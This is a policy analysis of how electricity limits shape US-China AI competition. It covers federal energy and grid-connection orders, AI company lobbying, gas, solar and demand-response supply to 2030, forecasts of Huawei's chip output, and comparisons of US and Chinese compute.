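On January 14, 2025, six days before he left office, President Biden issued an order on power for AI, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*. He directed the Defense and Energy Departments to each look for at least three sites on federal land that companies could lease for leading AI data centers, to be running by the end of 2027. Developers were to pay for the infrastructure and match their data centers with new clean power. Biden relied on his general powers as president and on the government's ownership of the land. The order's opening sections refer to competitors "racing to take the lead" in AI but don't name China.

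On January 20 President Trump declared a national energy emergency under the National Emergencies Act, letting agencies use emergency powers to approve energy projects faster. His definition of energy included oil, gas, coal, uranium, geothermal heat and hydropower, but not wind or solar. This order didn't name China either, though it mentioned hostile foreign actors.

The two presidents disagreed about AI safety, but Brookings' *Interwoven frontiers* found that both administrations saw energy as an important part of AI competition, and that Chinese leaders had linked energy and AI less explicitly.

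The comparison with China became official in July 2025, when the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* stated that American energy capacity has barely grown since the 1970s, that China has expanded its grid quickly, and that American AI dominance depends on changing the American trend. The claim about the 1970s is exaggerated. According to CSIS, growth in American electricity demand has been slowing since then but did not come close to zero until about 2007.

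The plan recommends keeping old power plants open, drawing on backup generators when demand peaks, and giving priority in grid connections to plants that can run on demand. It also suggests looking for ways large users could cut their consumption at critical times.

Trump put part of the plan into effect the same day with an order on permits, the White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). It covers data centers that add more than 100 megawatts of demand, along with the power lines, power plants and chip factories that serve them. The order does three main things:

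- It offers financial support, such as loans, grants and tax incentives, to projects that qualify.
- It reduces environmental reviews. For example, agencies are to presume that a project doesn't need a federal review merely because it receives federal money, if that money covers less than half the cost.
- It opens federal land, including military bases, to data centers and related projects.

The order relies on existing environmental and land laws and doesn't mention China. It also revoked Biden's order, including the requirement for clean power.

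These measures deal with only some of the delays. A president can speed up federal reviews and lease federal land, but he can't order a local government to approve a site on private land, and faster permits don't shorten the grid connection queue.

### Federal action on grid connections

In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright tried to speed up connections to the grid. He directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity transmission between states, to begin writing a rule for large users, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Acts to Unleash American Industry and Innovation* (2025). His draft covered users of more than 20 megawatts and would let a company apply to connect a data center and a power plant to the grid together.

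Wright used section 403 of the law that created his department. Energy secretaries have seldom used this power, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Administration Tees up Major Expansion of FERC Jurisdiction Over Large-Load Interconnections* (2025). The proposal was contentious because states have traditionally regulated how customers connect to the grid. Mark Christie, a former FERC chairman, asked who would pay and whether the federal government was encroaching on state authority (Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *U.S. Secretary of Energy Requests Acceleration of Large Load Interconnection* (2025)).

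FERC took a narrower approach on June 18, 2026, when it ordered the six regional grid operators it regulates to justify or change their rules for large users. It acted under section 206 of the Federal Power Act, which allows it to correct unreasonable terms of service. After reading hundreds of comments, the commission had decided that an ordinary rulemaking would be too inefficient, according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Presses Grid Operators on Data Center, Large Load Interconnections* (2026). Sorg and Paullin reported in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (2026) that the orders fell short of what the Trump administration wanted. FERC said the orders would help with "leading the global race on artificial intelligence", but its announcement did not name China.

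Morgan Lewis describes several changes that FERC suggested:

- Grid operators would treat users of 50 megawatts or more as a separate category and finish studying their requests within 60 to 90 days.
- A data center could connect before the grid upgrades it needs are complete, if it accepts that the operator may cut its supply in the meantime.
- A data center with its own generation could reserve less grid capacity. For example, a site that needs 500 megawatts and produces 400 could reserve only 100.
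- Large users would sign agreements to pay for the upgrades they cause, even if they never use the power.

The second and third changes would help flexible data centers most. They would also put to use some of the spare power that Epoch AI says the grid has outside peak hours.

FERC's orders don't apply to the main Texas grid or to utilities elsewhere that don't belong to a regional grid. Texas is one of the two states where CSIS expects the most data center capacity by 2030.

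Little of this was final by December 2026. FERC had approved a faster process for large users and nearby power plants in the Southwest Power Pool, which covers much of the central United States. In December 2025, FERC had also ordered PJM to write clear rules for data centers beside power plants.

But in October 2026 FERC rejected most of PJM's plan to cut the power supply of large users that don't bring matching new generation. It found that the plan intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

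The major grid operators filed their proposals on November 16, according to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026). PJM proposed studying large users and power plants together in a one-year review. That is at least four times as long as FERC suggested for studying a large user alone, but it could still save time for a data center that needs a new power plant.

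### What the AI companies asked for

While the government was working on these rules, three companies publicly compared American and Chinese power supplies. Anthropic published *Build AI in America* (2025) in July. OpenAI published *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025) in September, and in October OpenAI (2025) sent the White House a letter about what it called the "electron gap". In November Nvidia's Jensen Huang told the Financial Times that China was going to win the AI race, citing its cheaper energy and lighter regulation. He soon softened this, saying that China was just behind and America had to race ahead.

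| Company | Claim about power | What it wanted | What it could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | American AI will need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028 | Federal sites, faster reviews, federal approval of some power lines | Room for its own training runs |
| OpenAI | China added 429 gigawatts in 2024, the United States 51 | 100 gigawatts of new capacity a year, tax credits, a reserve of raw materials | Cheaper financing for its data centers |
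| Nvidia | Cheap power helps China | Lighter regulation at home and access to the Chinese market | More chip sales in both countries |

Anthropic expected a single training run to need a 2-gigawatt data center in 2027 and a 5-gigawatt one in 2028. If four or five American companies each need 5 gigawatts, training would take 20 to 25 gigawatts, and Anthropic assumed that running the models for users would take at least as much more. It checked the total against other forecasts, including one from RAND. RAND's forecast was 117 gigawatts worldwide by 2028, and the United States would need almost half of that to keep its share.

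Anthropic's forecast for single training runs now looks high. Patel puts the main training run of the company's Mythos model at under 200 megawatts, less than a tenth of what Anthropic forecast for 2027. The forecast total could still be right if serving users takes more power than Anthropic assumed. But that would weaken the case for a few giant federal sites, because smaller data centers closer to users can do that work.

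OpenAI's target of 100 gigawatts a year would add, in one year, twice the capacity Anthropic thought the whole American AI industry would need in 2028. OpenAI meant the target to also cover ordinary growth in demand and the replacement of old plants. Comparing the 429 gigawatts China added with America's 51 exaggerates the gap in usable electricity, because most of China's additions were wind and solar.

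OpenAI had more to gain from its request for a tax credit. Congress created the credit to bring chip factories to the United States, and OpenAI wanted to extend it to AI data centers, servers and grid equipment (Outlook Business' *OpenAI Urges US to Widen Chips Act Tax Credit*). The credit covers 35 percent of qualifying investments. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, the credit would be worth about $13 billion per gigawatt if it covered everything, or $4 billion if it covered only the site and buildings. OpenAI's *Seizing the AI opportunity* lists planned sites totaling almost 7 gigawatts, so OpenAI and its partners could save between about $30 billion and $90 billion.

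Critics said this would expose taxpayers to risk and distort the market. A November 2025 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee described it as using a credit for semiconductor supply chains to subsidize OpenAI's data centers. The change would probably require a new law.

Some of OpenAI's requests would have benefited it less directly and would also have helped other electricity customers. Latitude Media's *OpenAI pushes the White House to invest in the grid* reports that the company also called for new transmission lines and for large users to be more flexible about when they draw power.

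### Why China's electricity doesn't yet give it an AI lead

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link* lists energy, data and talent as areas where China may have an advantage, and argues that AI systems are "only as strong as their weakest input". It concludes that the United States should try to lead in all of them. But the same principle implies that China's large power supply does little for its AI as long as chips are its weakest input. The chips Huawei makes in a year would need about 3.2 gigawatts, less than 1 percent of the capacity China added in 2024.

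Total electricity supply is a poor measure of which country is ahead in AI. China uses about twice as much electricity as the United States, yet Americans for Responsible Innovation estimates that Chinese data centers used 140 terawatt-hours in 2024, compared with 184 to 231 for American ones. It is more useful to compare each country's chips with the power it can deliver to them.

The argument about China is more convincing over a longer period. If Chinese factories eventually make enough good chips, China could power them quickly, while the United States might still be waiting for transmission lines that take ten years to build. To avoid that, Washington would have to start building before the Chinese chips existed. This is a good reason to begin long projects now, but it isn't evidence that China's power supply threatens the American lead today.

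American power shortages also make the American lead smaller than it could be when companies have chips that they can't switch on. The case for faster grid connections would therefore be almost as strong if China's grid had stopped growing.

### Power policy and chip controls

Most people who compare the two countries' power supplies want faster permits, not looser chip controls. None of the presidential orders on power changes the export rules, and the AI Action Plan also calls for stopping adversaries from "free-riding" on American innovation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly argued for strict chip controls, and Americans for Responsible Innovation backed the GAIN AI Act.

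Nvidia is the main exception. It benefits both if American customers get more electricity and if Washington lets it sell to China. When Huang made his remarks, the administration was refusing to let Nvidia sell its Blackwell chips there. A month later, Trump agreed to allow sales of the H200. The timing doesn't prove that the argument about electricity influenced him, since Nvidia had been lobbying for months on several grounds.

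The case for loosening controls depends on a different claim, that American companies lack the electricity to run the chips they would otherwise buy. Brookings used that claim to argue against the GAIN AI Act. The claim can support selling surplus chips, within the limits described in the previous section.

Anyone who thinks China's lead in electricity, the "electron gap", is large has a reason to want stricter chip controls. China has the power to run every chip it imports, and the shortage of chips stops it from using that advantage.

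### Household bills

When a utility builds a line or substation for a data center, it usually recovers the cost from its customers over many years. If the data center arrives late or uses less power than planned, other customers may have to pay. FERC's June 2026 orders were partly a response to this problem. *FERC acts to force US markets to protect electricity ratepayers* (Tamborrino and Kirkland, 2026) describes them as the start of a sweeping investigation into how utilities divide the costs.

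Even with an agreement to pay for new power lines, data centers can raise bills by competing for a limited supply of generation. The Carnegie Mellon estimate of an 8 percent rise in the average bill by 2030 is a national figure, and the rise would be much larger in some regions.

Supporters of data centers reply that a large new customer can lower everyone else's bills by sharing the fixed costs of the grid. This is plausible where the grid has spare capacity, but less so where the utility must build new plants.

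Companies have also promised to cover the cost of the power supply their data centers need. Microsoft did so in January 2026, and several large technology companies signed a White House pledge in March. The pledge isn't legally binding. The agreements FERC has proposed would protect customers better because a grid operator could enforce them.

### Pollution and local consent

On-site power can add pollution near people's homes. In June 2025 the NAACP, a civil rights group, gave notice that it would sue xAI for running gas turbines in Memphis without the air permits it said the company needed. xAI said it was complying with the law, and the county later granted a permit for 15 turbines. In 2024 IFP suggested that companies could eventually capture the carbon dioxide from such turbines or replace them with nuclear and geothermal plants, but carbon capture would do little about the other pollutants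 that worry neighbors.

Some of the proposals to build faster would also give local communities less power to stop projects they object to. Anthropic recommended building on federal land partly because projects there don't need state or local zoning approval, which it called one of the most common causes of failure for energy projects. It also proposed choosing sites carefully to limit the effects on nearby communities, and said the United States should not copy China's approach to permits.

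Opponents have tried to stop new data center construction altogether. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium in December 2025. Legislators in several states, including New York, proposed statewide pauses in 2026. Maine's legislature passed one in April, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it.

A common argument against a moratorium is that it would help China. A moratorium in one state would have little effect on the American lead, because most projects could move elsewhere. A long national moratorium would shrink the lead even if Chinese growth didn't speed up, because it would slow American growth while China kept adding chips. But this doesn't answer the objections about bills and air quality, and it is a weak argument against making developers pay their costs or meet pollution limits.

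### Curbs on wind and solar power

The Trump administration has also made some kinds of power harder to build. A tax law that Trump signed in July 2025 ends the main credits for wind and solar farms that begin construction after July 4, 2026, unless they are running by the end of 2027. In December 2025 the Interior Department halted five offshore wind projects, including one that Dominion Energy was building off Virginia. Courts let Dominion resume work the next month. Dominion supplies Northern Virginia's data centers, and its 2024 plan relied on 12 gigawatts of solar, 6 of offshore wind and 6 of gas, according to CSIS.

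The administration prefers plants that can run at any hour, which are more dependable at peak demand. IFP also thought that solar and wind alone were mostly unsuitable for data centers that run around the clock. Keeping coal plants open helps too, because when one closes, utilities must replace its reliable capacity before they can serve new customers. CSIS says that delaying closures frees new plants for data centers, but that the coal fleet is old and the need to replace it will return in the 2030s.

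But gas and coal can't add the 100 gigawatts a year that OpenAI proposed. In the largest American gas boom, from 2001 to 2005, companies built just over 220 gigawatts, or about 44 gigawatts a year, which is less than half of OpenAI's target. When CSIS wrote in 2025, manufacturers already had gas turbine orders extending past 2028. CSIS expects new nuclear plants to contribute mainly after 2030. Until then, the United States could reach the target only by building far more solar and wind power, as China has done.

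## Will American power limits ease before Chinese chip output catches up?

American power limits will probably ease first, perhaps from 2028. Even in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei makes the equivalent of 12 million to 18 million H100 chips in 2030, which is less than Nvidia is making in 2026. When American limits will ease is less certain, because forecasts of how much power American AI will need in 2030 range from 30 to about 250 gigawatts.

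### Gas turbines

Three companies make about 85 percent of the world's gas turbines. GE Vernova (2026) planned to reach an annual output of 20 gigawatts in the third quarter of 2026, and expects 24 in 2028 and 30 in 2030. Siemens Energy plans 22 gigawatts a year through 2027 and more than 30 by 2028. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries plans to double its output over two years, but Epoch AI couldn't say how many gigawatts that means.

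Gas turbine orders have grown faster than output. In December 2025, GE Vernova expected to end the year with 80 gigawatts of orders and reservations (Business Wire). By October 2026 it had 122 gigawatts, enough to fill its planned production until about mid-2031. In July it was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). By October it had sold production slots for 2032, and it expected to charge about 50 percent more per kilowatt for 2026 orders than for 2025 orders (Ehsan 2026, *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%*).

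The other two companies also have long backlogs, which Jaffe (2026) put in August at 69 gigawatts for Siemens Energy and 35 gigawatts for Mitsubishi's large turbines. Siemens Energy's customers wait three years or more, as Penrod reported in *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* (2026).

Because of these waits, older estimates of construction time are now too short. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a large gas plant took 36 to 48 months from order to operation. A company that orders a large turbine from GE Vernova today may wait about five years for the turbine alone, unless it buys another customer's place in the queue.

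The price increase matters less than the wait, because chips cost much more than power. High prices also attract other manufacturers. Italy's Ansaldo Energia has returned to the American market, as Sonal Patel reported in *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (2026).

By a rough estimate, new gas turbines from GE Vernova and Siemens Energy could give AI in the United States 10 to 33 gigawatts by 2030. The two companies plan to make 215 gigawatts of turbines from 2027 to 2030. If the American share matches the country's share of their recent revenue, about 63 gigawatts will go to the United States. Grid planners count on about 80 percent of a gas plant's capacity at peak demand, which leaves 50 gigawatts. AI's share of that is the least certain part of the estimate. About 20 percent of GE Vernova's gas customers are buying for data centers, while Epoch AI put AI's share of Siemens Energy's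 recent orders at 65 percent. These two percentages give the low and high ends of the range, which excludes whatever AI gets from other manufacturers.

### Small turbines and on-site power

A company that can't wait can buy smaller turbines based on jet engines and put them beside its data center. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that small gas turbines took 18 to 24 months from order to operation, about half as long as large plants. They can cost over 50 percent more. GE Vernova took orders for 61 of these turbines and 52 large ones in the second quarter of 2026, according to Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026).

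On-site turbines avoid the grid connection queue, but they still need a gas supply and air permits. They also come from some of the same manufacturers as turbines for grid power plants, so a rush to buy them could lengthen the wait for both.

### Solar power with batteries

Solar panels are easier to get than turbines. American factories could make 55 gigawatts of them a year by mid-2025, and developers installed about 40 gigawatts in 2024. At the 2024 pace, developers would add 200 gigawatts in five years. Because data centers run around the clock, Epoch AI counts that as enough for about 40 gigawatts of data centers.

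Connecting a large solar project to the grid can take five to seven years. A data center with its own panels, batteries and some backup gas generation could be running in about two years, according to a report that Epoch AI cites. A one-gigawatt data center that needs five gigawatts of panels would need about 150 square kilometers of land for them, or two and a half times the area of Manhattan. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI knew of no plans for a gigawatt-scale data center powered mainly by solar.

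Battery capacity is growing by about 20 gigawatts a year, which would bring it to roughly 100 gigawatts by 2030. But a two-year project that starts now would finish after 2027, too late for the federal tax credit.

### Demand response

Demand response could supply more power than either gas or solar, and sooner, because it uses power plants that already exist. Epoch AI cites a study that found the American grid could serve about 76 gigawatts of new data centers if they cut their electricity use by 0.25 percent over the year, or 126 gigawatts with a 1 percent cut.

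A 0.25 percent cut is equal to switching off for 22 hours a year. The study spreads it over about 85 hours, so a data center would lose about a quarter of its power on average during those hours. Judging by Colangelo and colleagues' tests, a cut of that size would slow the median dense-model training job by about a fifth. Over a year, the data center would lose only about 0.2 percent of its training work, though the tests measured only the chips, not the rest of the site.

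The harder problem is making sure that data centers cut their power use. In a heatwave, a grid operator might need dozens of them to do so within the same few hours, and a few failures could cause blackouts. Google has agreed to such cuts in Indiana and Tennessee, but nobody has tried them at close to 76 gigawatts. Epoch AI thinks the study may be too optimistic. Federal regulators rejected most of PJM's plan for compulsory cuts in October 2026.

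The spare capacity can also be used only once. After new data centers have taken it up, further growth requires new power plants.

### Faster grid connections

The changes grid operators proposed in November 2026 could begin to help in 2027 if regulators approve them. They would mostly let data centers use existing power sooner. Sites would still need transformers, and Siemens Energy doesn't expect to finish its 50 percent expansion of transformer capacity until 2030. GE Vernova is buying Trench Group, which makes high-voltage equipment, for $9 billion, but buying existing factories doesn't by itself increase production.

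### Whether this is enough for 2030

| Route | Possible supply for AI by 2030 | Time needed for a new project | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines | 10 to 33 GW | 18 to 24 months for small ones, three to five years or more for large ones | Factory capacity |
| Solar with batteries | Up to 40 GW | About 2 years off the grid, 5 to 7 on it | Land and grid connections |
| Demand response | Up to 76 GW | Depends on local rules | Unproven at this scale |
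| New geothermal plants | Hundreds of megawatts by 2028, perhaps 40 GW by 2035 | Several years | Few plants running yet |

Gas and solar could together supply 50 to 73 gigawatts. That covers most of Epoch AI's forecast of 30 to 80 gigawatts, but not the 100 gigawatts it uses to test its argument. If demand response delivered half of what the study found, the total would be 88 to 111 gigawatts.

This may overstate the supply, because it counts all new solar power as available for AI, and other customers will want some of it. But the demand forecasts include data centers that already have power, so the amount still needed is smaller than the forecast totals.

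If Nvidia's sales continue at the latest quarterly rate and three-quarters of the chips go to the United States, they would need about 16 gigawatts of new American power a year, at Epoch AI's cost per gigawatt. The 88 to 111 gigawatts would average 22 to 28 a year from 2027 to 2030, which is enough for current sales. But Nvidia expects rapid growth in 2027, and much of the new turbine capacity comes after that, so power could become scarcer before it becomes easier to get.

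If demand reached 250 gigawatts, as some forecasts suggest, these routes would supply less than half of it. Epoch AI doubts demand will grow that much, partly because the data centers would cost about $7.5 trillion.

### Huawei's output in 2028

Epoch AI projects that Huawei could make just under 1 million H100e in 2028 using only Chinese HBM, about 1 percent of Nvidia's output that year. This assumes that CXMT expands its HBM production from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. It also assumes that Huawei's share of that memory falls from 75 to 65 percent as other Chinese designers grow.

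That would be barely more than the 880,000 H100e Huawei is making in 2026, because much of this year's output depends on foreign memory or on slower memory that isn't HBM. Smuggling would raise the 2028 figure, and so would making more chips with slower memory, like the 950PR, though Huawei's published plans include no others. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese companies supply, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would make about 11 million H100e, or 11 percent of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI considers this extreme case implausible.

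As the memory shortage eases, the weakness of Huawei's chips matters more:

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei with Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute | About 200 times | About 100 times |

Huawei does better on memory bandwidth. By that measure, its output rises from 1.4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2 percent in 2028.

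The 2028 figures depend partly on Nvidia's plans for its Rubin Ultra chip. According to early reports, the chip would have a terabyte of memory, but the worldwide memory shortage may lead Nvidia to use as little as 192 gigabytes. Nvidia would then get more compute from each gigabyte, and Huawei would compare less well on this measure.

### The optimistic case for 2030

Analysts expect CXMT to triple its total memory capacity by 2030 and raise the share used for HBM from 9 percent to more than 30 percent. That would give it about ten times as much HBM capacity as at the end of 2026. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, all Chinese manufacturers together would process 600,000 HBM wafers a month, 18 times as many as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make the equivalent of 12 million to 18 million H100s in 2030.

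This requires more than building memory factories. Huawei's output of chips with Chinese HBM would rise 100- to 150-fold from about 120,000 H100e in 2026. The 18-fold growth in wafers would account for only part of that. Another part would come from a lag, since much of CXMT's 2026 expansion won't show up in chips until 2027. The rest would have to come from better yields and faster chips.

SMIC would also have to grow very quickly. At the defect rate used earlier for Huawei's phone chip, one wafer yields about 31 Ascend 950s, or 15.5 H100e. Making 12 million to 18 million H100e in a year would take 65,000 to 97,000 wafers a month, more than twenty times what Huawei's 950s need in 2026. SMIC's next process should fit about 20 percent more transistors into the same area, which would only modestly reduce the number of wafers needed.

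### Stacked logic

Huawei's main plan for faster chips after 2030 is to stack one logic die on top of another, which it calls LogicFolding. Signals can then take a short vertical path between the dies instead of a long one across a single die. The dies connect through tiny copper pads pressed directly together, a technique known as hybrid bonding.

Huawei is trying stacked logic first in phone chips. It reports that its 2026 phone chip has 54 percent more transistors per square millimeter than the previous one and uses 41 percent less power. Its first Ascend AI chip with stacked logic is due in 2030. By 2031, Huawei aims to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometer process with two stacked layers, though the chip would use more power than one made with that process.

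AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips because they are larger and produce far more heat. If 35 percent of 400-square-millimeter dies work and Huawei bonds them without testing first, only about 12 percent of two-die stacks will work. Huawei could avoid much of this loss by bonding only dies that pass testing, but it would then have to place each die very precisely.

American controls don't cover the machines that bond the dies, though they cover some of the equipment that makes the vertical wiring through the dies. But Nvidia is also expected to stack logic in its 2028 Feynman chips, two years before Huawei and with much denser dies.

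### More optimistic forecasts for China

Some forecasters are more optimistic about China even though they don't expect it to make advanced lithography machines soon. Aschenbrenner, for example, thought a 7-nanometer process might be enough. Bernstein's forecast of a surplus of less powerful chips by 2028 could come true even if Epoch AI is right, because China could make enough of these chips for its customers and still produce far less computing power than Nvidia.

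Epoch AI assumes that Chinese companies won't make their own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. Making them sooner would close only part of the gap with Nvidia. If SMIC eliminated its twofold disadvantage in transistor density by 2028 and nothing else changed, Nvidia's total advantage would fall from about 100 times to 50, and Huawei would still have too little memory.

### The two calendars

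| Year | US power | Chinese AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | New grid connection rules could take effect; small turbines ordered in 2025 start running | Huawei plans the Ascend 960; CXMT reaches 55,000 HBM wafers a month |
| 2028 | GE Vernova makes 24 GW of turbines a year and Siemens Energy more than 30 | Huawei makes about 1 million H100e with Chinese HBM; it plans the Ascend 970 for late in the year |
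| 2029 | Siemens Energy delivers large turbines ordered in 2026 | Huawei plans the Ascend 980, without stacked logic |
| 2030 | GE Vernova makes 30 GW of turbines a year; AI needs 30 to 100 GW in Epoch AI's forecasts | Huawei makes 12 million to 18 million H100e in the optimistic case; first Ascend with stacked logic |
| 2031 | GE Vernova delivers turbines reserved in mid-2026 | Huawei aims for the density of a 1.4-nanometer process |

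The turbine figures are for worldwide output, and both columns rely heavily on companies' own plans, which often slip.

### If US power eases first

Once American companies have enough electricity to run all the chips they can buy, making new chips for China is more likely to leave them with fewer. Blocking those chips would still deprive China of their full performance. The controls would then be most useful, and nobody could defend the sales by arguing that American companies lacked the electricity to run the chips.

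An early sign of easing would be GE Vernova signing fewer gigawatts of orders and reservations than it ships. It signed 52 gigawatts in the first nine months of 2026, according to the Russian report *GE Vernova order book reaches $197 billion* (ServerNews, 2026), with about 21 in the first quarter, 20 in the second and 11 in the third. *GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage manufacturer* (Martucci, 2026) describes this as a slowdown, but the company still signed more than twice the 5 gigawatts it shipped in the third quarter. Signings may also have fallen partly because some buyers were unwilling to wait until 2032.

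Siemens Energy's executives think high demand for gas turbines could last until 2035 (Penrod, 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*), though they have an interest in saying so. Turbine prices could also be a misleading guide to US demand. GE Vernova expects its average price to fall in the fourth quarter because it will sell more turbines for 50-hertz grids, which the United States doesn't use.

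Better signs that American power limits are easing would be large data centers reliably cutting their power use during a heatwave, and turbine buyers reselling their places in the queue at a discount.

### If Chinese chips arrive first

The least likely order before 2030 is that Chinese chip output catches up before American power limits ease. If that happened, blocking weaker chips such as the H200 would have little effect on China, because Huawei could supply similar ones. The controls on the best chips would still make Chinese computing more expensive and less efficient. American companies couldn't extend their lead by buying more chips, because they couldn't power them.

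Even the optimistic 2030 chip output probably wouldn't make electricity China's main limit. At Horinger's efficiency, those chips would need 25 to 38 gigawatts of IT power, at most about half the average output of the wind and solar plants China built in 2025. A lack of customers or money could become the limit before electricity does, especially for chips used to answer users' requests.

The first signs that Chinese chip output is catching up would be falling Ascend prices, Huawei reviving its plans to sell AI chips abroad, and CXMT passing 55,000 HBM wafers a month well before the end of 2027. Sales of bonding machines are harder to interpret because Chinese companies can also use them to make memory. China's share of sales at Besi, the leading maker of one type, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter.

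### If neither happens by 2030

If both limits lasted, the United States would have some chips it couldn't power, while China could use almost any chip it could import. The controls would keep their full effect on China, but pressure to relax them would be strongest, because Nvidia would have chips to sell and American labs would lose little if it sold them to China. Those sales would also reduce the American lead the most for each chip Americans gave up.

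Electricity already limits AI growth in parts of the United States, and the problem could spread in 2027 if chip deliveries grow faster than new power connections. The clearest sign would be American companies postponing chip deliveries while prices for Huawei's Ascend chips kept rising in China. Postponed deliveries alone could also mean the companies were short of money.

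## Is the American lead in computing power growing or shrinking?

The American lead is growing, whether we measure each country's installed compute, the compute it adds each year or the compute in its largest data center. But the best Chinese AI models are less than a year behind the best American ones, a much smaller gap than we would expect from the difference in compute.

| Measure | United States | China | Ratio | Lead |
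|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed compute (share of world total since 2022) | 72% | About 10% | 7 to 1 | Growing |
| Compute added in 2026 | 17 million H100e or more | About 1.5 million H100e | At least 11 to 1 | Probably growing |
| Largest known site, November 2026 | 1,112,000 H100e | 81,000 H100e | 14 to 1 | Growing |

### Installed compute

The best estimate of installed compute comes from customs records. Factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, so trade data show where most of them go. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* combines these records with estimates of Chinese production and finds that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China.

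Another method is to count chips by who bought them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies. This estimate leaves out smuggled chips, which explains most of the difference from the customs figure. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by then, or about a third of China's total. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million H100e, so the smuggled chips would add about 4 percentage points to China's share.

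These figures imply that China had about 2 million H100e at the end of 2025. The estimate for smuggling ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, so China's total could be between 1.6 million and 2.9 million. Some of the evidence for smuggling comes from mismatched trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

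An older estimate from Epoch AI, for May 2025, gave the United States about 75 percent and China 15 percent. That estimate covered only known clusters of chips, which make up a small part of the world total, so comparing it with the newer estimate doesn't show that China's share has fallen by a third. Epoch AI's consistently measured data is better evidence of a growing lead, because it shows Chinese companies' share of compute falling over time. According to the Taiwanese report *US holds over 70 percent of global AI compute* (Ho, 2026), the American share of new compute also rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026. Some of that gain may have come at the expense of countries other than China.

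### Compute added each year

The American lead in installed compute grows whenever the ratio of American to Chinese compute is higher for new compute than for existing compute.

In 2026 China is getting about 1.5 million H100e from all sources, not counting chips it rents abroad. Nvidia alone is making about 23 million. If three-quarters of those go to the United States, it is adding about 17 million, at least 11 times as much as China, before counting Google's and Amazon's chips. If the United States had three-quarters of the world's compute at the end of 2025, its total would rise from about 6.4 times China's to about 8.5 times in a year. The Nvidia figure uses total processing performance (TPP), which overstates the performance of its newest chips, but even if the figure were a third too high, the lead would still grow.

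Some estimates give a much higher ratio. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an IFP estimate that the United States will produce 43 to 111 times as much AI compute as Huawei in 2026. That estimate compares production, so it leaves out the Nvidia chips China imports or smuggles and chips from other Chinese designers. It is also based on a lower forecast of Huawei's production than Epoch AI's.

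The American lead in installed computing power responds quickly to changes in annual chip supply. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, chips less than a year old make up about 60 percent of installed computing power. A change in export policy could therefore substantially change each country's total within a year or two.

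If China let in the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, the ratio of new American to new Chinese compute would fall from 11:1 to about 8:1, and the American lead would still grow slightly. But if the US allowed Blackwell sales and Chinese companies spent $50 billion on B300s, the ratio would fall to about 3:1 and the lead would shrink.

### The largest site and the largest labs

Liang (2026) reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that in July 2026 China had only three of the roughly 60 largest AI data centers in operation or under construction. Huawei's Horinger site has about 7 percent of the compute of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. The 60 or so sites accounted for about 27 percent of the world's AI compute, so this measure leaves out most chips.

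The gap between the largest American and Chinese sites will probably widen. Epoch AI expects Horinger to grow by about three-quarters by early 2028. If the largest American site keeps doubling every seven months, it will more than quadruple in that time. China would need a site of about 350,000 H100e by then to keep the present ratio. Z.ai's one-gigawatt site could reach that size, but only if the company obtained several hundred thousand chips.

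Differences between individual labs are harder to measure because few of them publish their compute. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At late-2025 rental prices, that would pay for about 1.1 million H200s running around the clock. According to leaked minutes of his investor meeting, Liang Wenfeng said DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia chips.

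But DeepSeek is small even by Chinese standards. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $4.4 billion a quarter. That money has to cover Alibaba's cloud customers as well as its own models.

Leading American labs are also increasing their share of the world's compute. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, both faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI explains that they can do this because other companies still use much of the world's AI compute. Once the leading labs have most of it, their compute can't grow much faster than total supply.

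### Why CSIS found only a threefold lead

CSIS used shipment data from SemiAnalysis to project that the United States would have 14.3 million accelerators at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, a lead of about 3 to 1. This lead is much smaller than the lead in H100e because CSIS counted all chips equally, regardless of speed.

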